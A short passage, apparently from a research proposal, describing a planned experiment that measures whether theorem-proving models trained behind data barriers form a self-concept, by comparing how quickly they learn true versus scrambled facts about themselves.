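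Finally, the researchers would give each solver documents about itself, starting with a few and gradually adding more. They would record how many it needed before it used those facts in new situations, then compare that with the number needed for a scrambled set of facts. A solver that needed far fewer documents for the true facts would have had most of a self-concept already.

The separation would have held, at least for proofs and at this size, if the solvers behind every barrier proved as many theorems as the rest, showed no sign of a self-concept, and learned true and scrambled facts about themselves at the same speed. If the assistant conversations accounted for the whole difference between solvers, designers could leave the main training text alone. If a self-concept appeared in all 24 solvers, learning to write proofs or reading about people would be enough to produce one, and none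 of these barriers would prevent it.
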